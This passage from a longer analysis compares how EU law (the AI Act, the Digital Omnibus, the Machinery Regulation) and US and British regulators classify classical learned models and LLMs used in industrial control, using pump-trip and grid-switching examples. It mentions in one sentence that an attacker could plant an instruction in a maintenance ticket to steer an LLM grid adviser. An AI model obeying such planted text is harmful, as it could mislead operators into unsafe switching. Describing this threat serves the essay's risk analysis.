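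The researchers would count how often operators approved a wrong action or refused a right one, and record which instruments they looked at. They would repeat the test giving operators 90 seconds and 15 minutes to decide, with and without requiring them to name a cause first. If operators approved 35 per cent of wrong setpoints presented as numbers and 50 per cent of wrong proposals presented as written arguments, the researchers would need about 170 wrong proposals in each form for an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference. With each operator judging four wrong proposals in each form, that would require at least 43 operators for one combination of conditions. A second comparison would use each model's natural delay and typical errors, since a plant would experience both.

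If operators catch fewer errors in the written form, the suppliers' table requires human approval for the kind of model where approval is less effective. Regulators would then have to limit what an LLM's actions can do, whether or not a human approves them. If operators catch as many errors in both forms, the case for a command broker depends on how much time the process allows, and applies equally to a classical model that proposes a setpoint.

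## How laws and regulators treat the two kinds of model

A law can limit a model by its type, by the function it performs or by the harm its failure could cause. The suppliers' proposal to regulators combines type and potential harm. The European Union's AI Act classifies systems first by function and then by potential harm, and uses model type only for some extra duties. American rules for control systems mostly grade equipment by potential harm and apply to whatever software runs on it.

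### When AI becomes a safety component

The AI Act covers software that infers from its inputs how to produce predictions, recommendations or decisions, which includes both an LLM adviser and a small neural network. Its demanding duties apply only to systems it classes as high-risk. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) set out two routes to that classification. The first covers AI that is a regulated product, or a safety component of one, if the product needs an independent assessment. The second covers AI with a use listed in Annex III of the Act, such as a safety component in running critical digital infrastructure, road traffic, or the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity.

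Chemical plants and factories are not on that list. A learned controller on a European distillation column like the one at Yokkaichi could therefore be classed as high-risk only through the product route, for instance as a safety component of pressure equipment.

Both routes depend on the definition of "safety component", which the European Union changed in July 2026 through the "Digital Omnibus", *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026). A component now qualifies if it is intended to prevent or mitigate risks to the health and safety of people or property, or if its failure endangers them. AI that only assists users, optimises performance or automates a task for reasons unrelated to safety does not qualify, unless its failure would endanger health and safety.

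The failure test is hard to apply to a model that works beside a separate safety system. If the steam-heated vessel belonged to a district-heating plant and had the poor learned controller from the earlier calculation, the controller's supplier could argue that its failure endangers nobody because the shut-off valve would close. A safety engineer could answer that the risk has risen tenfold. The Act sets no failure rate to settle the argument.

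*Critical Infrastructure Spotlight* (2026), a briefing by the law firm McCann FitzGerald, notes that the draft guidelines also require the operator to be a "critical entity", an organisation that its government has designated under a separate EU directive on resilience. So the same model could be high-risk at a large city's waterworks but fall outside the critical-infrastructure category at a small town's.

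The European Commission's *Critical Infrastructure* page gives draft examples, some of which come close to the systems discussed here:

| AI system | High-risk? | The Commission's reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Pressure sensor in a water network | Yes | It meets the definition of a safety component |
| Anomaly detector that supports decisions on load distribution, grid stability or shutdown | Yes | These are critical functions |
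| Anomaly detector whose findings a grid operator checks | No | It only adds to the operator's information |
| Outage warning on which an operator may switch loads | No | It is one precaution among several, and a false warning causes no outage |
| Forecast of grid imbalances | No | It has no direct link to harm |
| Forecast of electricity demand | No | Separate systems handle safety |

The two anomaly detectors are hard to tell apart, since an operator who checks a detector's findings is presumably about to make a decision. The exclusion of the imbalance forecast is also surprising, because the European Commission accepts that an error in it can affect grid stability. By the Commission's reasoning, the forecast that overloaded the suppliers' fictional feeder would probably not have been high-risk either.

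These examples may change. The Commission published the draft guidelines on 19 May 2026, seven weeks before the Omnibus was signed, and took comments until 23 June. The final guidelines will not be binding either, and only the EU's Court of Justice can give an authoritative interpretation.

### What the provider and the operator must do

Most of the duties fall on the provider, the organisation that develops the system and sells it or puts it into service under its own name. Under Articles 9 to 15 of the Act, the provider must manage risks throughout the system's life, use suitable data, document the design and ensure that the system keeps logs. The provider must also make sure that people can oversee the system and that it achieves an "appropriate" level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. Once the system is in use, the provider has to monitor its performance and report serious incidents.

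Providers of AI systems for critical infrastructure check their own compliance with the EU AI Act. Among Annex III systems, the European Union currently lists outside assessors only for biometric ones. A safety integrity level (SIL) claim for the same pump trip would need a target failure rate and evidence for it, whereas the Act requires "appropriate" accuracy without giving a figure. Meeting the Act would therefore not show that the trip is reliable enough for the plant.

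The operator, whom the Act calls the deployer, must follow the provider's instructions, monitor the system, keep its logs for at least six months and assign competent people to oversee it. Article 14 requires the provider to design the system so that these people can stay aware of automation bias. Awareness may not be enough, since a warning about AI errors helped little at first in the cell-counting experiment.

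The high-risk duties apply from 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III and from 2 August 2028 for regulated products. The European Union postponed them from August 2026 and August 2027, respectively, because technical standards and national authorities were not ready.

If a supplier puts the first unit of a system on the market before the relevant date, that unit and later identical ones are exempt from the high-risk duties until their design changes significantly. A pump network installed in November 2027 could run for 15 years, a normal life for control equipment, without ever having to comply. Systems intended for public authorities have to comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design hasn't changed, and this deadline may apply to many municipal waterworks.

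This exemption gives owners a reason not to update a model, even when it has drifted and needs updating. It probably favours classical models, because a supplier can plausibly argue that retraining the same small network on recent data leaves its design unchanged. That argument is weaker when a provider replaces a hosted LLM with a different model.

### The extra duties when an LLM is built in

The EU's AI Act regulates AI systems by their risks and general-purpose models by their capabilities, as the European Parliament's research service summarises in its briefing *AI Act* (2025). Most large LLMs are general-purpose models. Their suppliers have had separate duties since August 2025, according to the National Law Review's *EU AI Act Readiness*, whether or not anybody uses the model in a plant.

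Article 53 requires the supplier of such a model to document it and tell the firms that build on it what it can and cannot do. Suppliers of the most capable models must also test them for large-scale ("systemic") risks and report serious incidents. These rules give the maker of an LLM-based control-room adviser some information it could not get by itself, but tests for systemic risk do not show whether the LLM's advice about a particular circuit breaker is correct.

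An LLM's broad usefulness also affects how the law classifies it. A neural network built for a pump has one purpose, which its provider can state in a sentence. According to the European Commission, if a provider presents a general-purpose system as suitable for almost anything and does not consistently exclude high-risk uses, the law will treat those uses as intended. Excluding them in the terms of service is not enough if the advertising promotes them.

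Suppose a grid company takes a general chatbot, which its provider has not sold for high-risk uses, and sets it up to advise on switching. If the new use is high-risk, the grid company becomes the provider and has to meet the provider's duties. The Omnibus obliges the original provider to help by supplying technical documentation, describing known failures and giving access for tests, unless it has clearly specified that nobody may turn its system into a high-risk one. In that case, the grid company would have to prove compliance with less information about the system.

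Under European Union law, a firm that builds an adviser on another developer's LLM must have a written agreement with the supplier about information and technical access. The requirement exempts free, open-source components, but not general-purpose models. A firm that downloads an open LLM to its own server gains control over versions and repeatability, but may still need an agreement with a developer it has had no contact with.

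The Commission's AI Office and national authorities also divide responsibility for supervision. The AI Office supervises general-purpose models, and usually also systems that a developer builds on its own model. Such systems are an exception when they are used in critical infrastructure, so national authorities would supervise an LLM-based grid adviser even if the LLM's developer had built it. If the adviser failed because of a fault in the LLM, an investigation might need both the AI Office and a national authority.

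### Learned safety functions in machines

The EU's Machinery Regulation, adopted in 2023 to apply from January 2027, has a separate rule for safety components with "self-evolving behaviour using machine learning approaches". Manufacturers must have these components assessed by an independent body. The regulation also requires manufacturers to set limits for the safety functions as part of their risk assessment, and it forbids any change the machine learns that could create a hazard.

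This rule separates learned behaviour from fixed logic, not classical models from generative ones. Its wording is unclear about frozen networks, the safest kind of learned model, because they evolve during training but not in service. A manufacturer could argue that the rule does not apply to them. An authority could reply that their behaviour still came from machine learning and is just as hard to inspect. The manufacturer's reading would encourage companies to freeze their models, which makes testing easier, but it would also let large, opaque networks avoid independent assessment.

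Until July 2026, a high-risk AI system in a machine would have had to satisfy both the AI Act and the Machinery Regulation in full. The European Union's Omnibus then removed most of the AI Act's direct requirements for such systems and required the Commission to add equivalent ones to the Machinery Regulation, to apply by 2 August 2028. *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026), by EUROGIP, a French organisation that follows workplace risks in Europe, describes the regulation as becoming the primary framework for AI that performs a safety function in a machine.

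From January 2027 until those requirements arrive, manufacturers must follow the regulation's existing text. Before the Omnibus was final, the law firm Taylor Wessing (2026) advised that, until official standards exist, manufacturers must base their risk assessments on current technical standards and consider the state of science and technology to limit their liability. For a pump trip controlled by a learned model, manufacturers would therefore rely on the functional-safety standards, whose specification for AI is unfinished.

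### Regulators in the United States and Britain

In the United States, the regulator depends on the type of plant. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) licenses reactors and judges a control system mainly by its importance to safety. The NRC's 2023 AI strategic plan describes a scale of autonomy that runs from no AI, through AI that advises people, to machine decisions without human intervention. A system's place on the scale does not depend on whether its model is generative.

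The NRC took a similar approach in a 2024 joint paper with the British and Canadian nuclear regulators. The three regulators proposed assessing AI by the consequences of its failure and its degree of autonomy. A small neural network and an LLM in the same role would therefore face the same initial assessment, although the LLM's developer would find it much harder to supply the evidence. The paper sets out principles and creates no new licensing requirements.

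The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) approves NERC's reliability standards for the grid and can enforce them with fines. NERC's cybersecurity standards rate computer systems as high, medium or low impact according to the damage their loss or misuse could do to the grid. A central test is whether the effect would occur within 15 minutes. Other standards require certified operators and make grid companies responsible for keeping the network within its limits. These rules apply equally to a conventional program, a support vector machine and an LLM.

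Voluntary guidance in the United States deals with AI more directly. In *Trustworthy AI in Critical Infrastructure Profile*, Sheh and Stanley (2026) announced in April that NIST plans to adapt its general AI risk framework into a profile for critical infrastructure, including industrial control systems. The standards body ANSI (2026) lists uses that the profile could cover, including optimisation systems that "degrade gracefully under adverse conditions while alerting human supervisors". This requirement concerns behaviour, so either a classical or a generative model could meet it. CISA's guidance remains the clearest official American advice that singles out LLMs.

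Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE) regulates workplaces through general duties, which require employers to reduce risks so far as is reasonably practicable. HSE expects a risk assessment for any use of AI that affects health and safety. This approach doesn't need a definition of AI and will not go out of date when a new kind of model appears. But each owner has to work out what is reasonably practicable for a technology with little operating history.

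### A neural network that trips a waterworks pump

A waterworks might use a small neural network with fixed weights to stop a pump before excess pressure bursts a water main. In the EU, the network would be a safety component because its purpose is to prevent harm, and it closely resembles the Commission's example of the pressure sensor. It would therefore be high-risk if the waterworks is a designated critical entity.

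The supplier then has to show that its training data were suitable, that it has managed the foreseeable risks and that the network is accurate enough for the task. If the waterworks trained the network itself, it has to show all this as the provider, in addition to its duties as the operator. The Annex III route does not require anyone outside the two organisations to approve the network before use.

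If a manufacturer sells the network as a safety component for pumps, the Machinery Regulation also applies, and an independent body may have to assess the network. The Omnibus sets the procedure for Annex III systems that are also part of a product that remains fully under the AI Act. Machinery is no longer fully under the Act, so a supplier to waterworks would be wise to ask the authorities which set of duties comes first.

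The functional-safety standards require less evidence if the trip only protects the pump's bearings, but the same trip might still count as a safety component under the AI Act, whose definition includes risks to property. The European Commission excludes a tool that predicts when a gas pipeline needs maintenance, because separate safety systems keep working. A network that only recommends inspecting the bearings would probably be excluded for the same reason.

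An American waterworks has less to prove to a regulator. Federal law requires a waterworks that serves more than 3,300 people to assess the risks to its equipment, including its automated systems, and to certify that it has done so. The law doesn't set a failure rate for pump-protection software or require separate approval for a neural network. In practice the waterworks has to convince its own engineers, its insurer and, after an accident, perhaps a court that the software is safe.

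If an LLM made the same trip decision, it would be high-risk in the EU for the same reasons. The waterworks or its supplier would also need information from the LLM's developer, and would find it far harder to show adequate accuracy. American law would treat the two models the same way, although CISA would advise against using the LLM.

### An LLM that recommends grid switching

An LLM might read alarms in a grid control room and recommend which circuit breakers to open or close, while a human operator makes the decision and sends the command. In the EU, whether the LLM is high-risk depends on which of the Commission's examples it resembles. Its supplier would cite the outage warning, which is not high-risk even though an operator may switch loads because of it.

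The comparison is weak. The European Commission excludes that system partly because a false warning does not cause an outage. A false recommendation can cause an outage if the operator follows it, or even a death, for example if the operator energises a line on which a crew is working. The adviser is closer to the detector that supports decisions on load distribution and shutdown. The Commission considers that detector high-risk even though people make the decisions. A careful supplier should assume that the adviser is high-risk if a critical entity will use it for live switching.

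The adviser's provider would then have to show that its recommendations are accurate enough and that operators can oversee them effectively. Showing effective oversight may be harder, because experts often accept wrong advice. The LLM's developer would have to supply documentation for the model, and the grid company would have to train its operators, monitor the adviser's performance and keep the logs. If the grid company had adapted a general chatbot itself, it would also take on the provider's obligations.

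The type of model matters more here than in the pump case. A classical program that ranked switching options would raise the same classification question, but it would have only one stated purpose and would not be built on a general-purpose model. Transparency rules also apply to the LLM adviser, even if it is not high-risk. The National Law Review notes that chatbots must be identified as AI and that AI-generated text must carry a machine-readable mark. These rules address deception, which is not the main danger in a control room.

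Under the American standards, the grid company would first have to decide whether the adviser belongs among the systems that can affect the grid within 15 minutes. It could argue that the adviser doesn't because it sends no commands, but an operator can act on a recommendation in seconds, and an attacker might exploit this by planting an instruction in a maintenance ticket. If the adviser is covered, the company has to prove to auditors that it controls access to the adviser and records changes, among other things, but not that the advice is right. The certified operator and the company remain responsible for the switching.

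The suppliers' proposal would bar an LLM, but not a classical model, from operating the breakers by itself if the switching could start a cascading outage. Neither the EU's law nor NERC's standards contain such a prohibition.

### Choosing between type and function

A rule based on model type is easy to apply at first. An inspector can usually tell an LLM from a regression, and a supplier knows what it may sell before it invests. But borderline cases are already causing difficulty. The European Union classifies AI by technology only to record which outside assessors are competent to examine which systems. Its list has separate codes for expert systems, for machine learning "excluding generative AI", for generative AI, and for emerging technologies such as agents. A pretrained time-series model that samples its forecasts token by token could fit under two of these codes. This ambiguity has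 little consequence when the code only determines who assesses the model, but it would be serious if the code determined whether the model could control a valve.

Lawmakers can keep the list from going out of date as quickly by putting it in an annex that officials can update, as the EU has done. They cannot easily stop suppliers from designing products to avoid it. For example, a firm could restrict an LLM to four possible answers and call it a classifier. The restriction might make the system safer, but the new name would not show that the LLM chooses well among those answers.

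Rules based on function last longer because tripping a pump is the same function whatever technology performs it. They are also harder to apply, as the Commission's conflicting examples show, and they can still change. The EU revised its definition of a safety component before the high-risk duties had applied to anyone. A rule based on intended purpose also depends partly on how the supplier describes its product. The other half of the definition, which covers what happens when the AI fails, is more important for control systems because it limits the supplier's influence over how the product is classified.

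However, rules based only on a model's function would miss the developer of a general-purpose LLM, which may not know that a grid company uses its model. Unless the law also gives developers duties based on the type of model they make, the grid company may be unable to get the information it needs. This is a better reason to regulate by model type than the claim that every classical model is safer. It justifies requiring more disclosure from LLM suppliers, but not accepting less evidence for an opaque classical network that can trip a pump.
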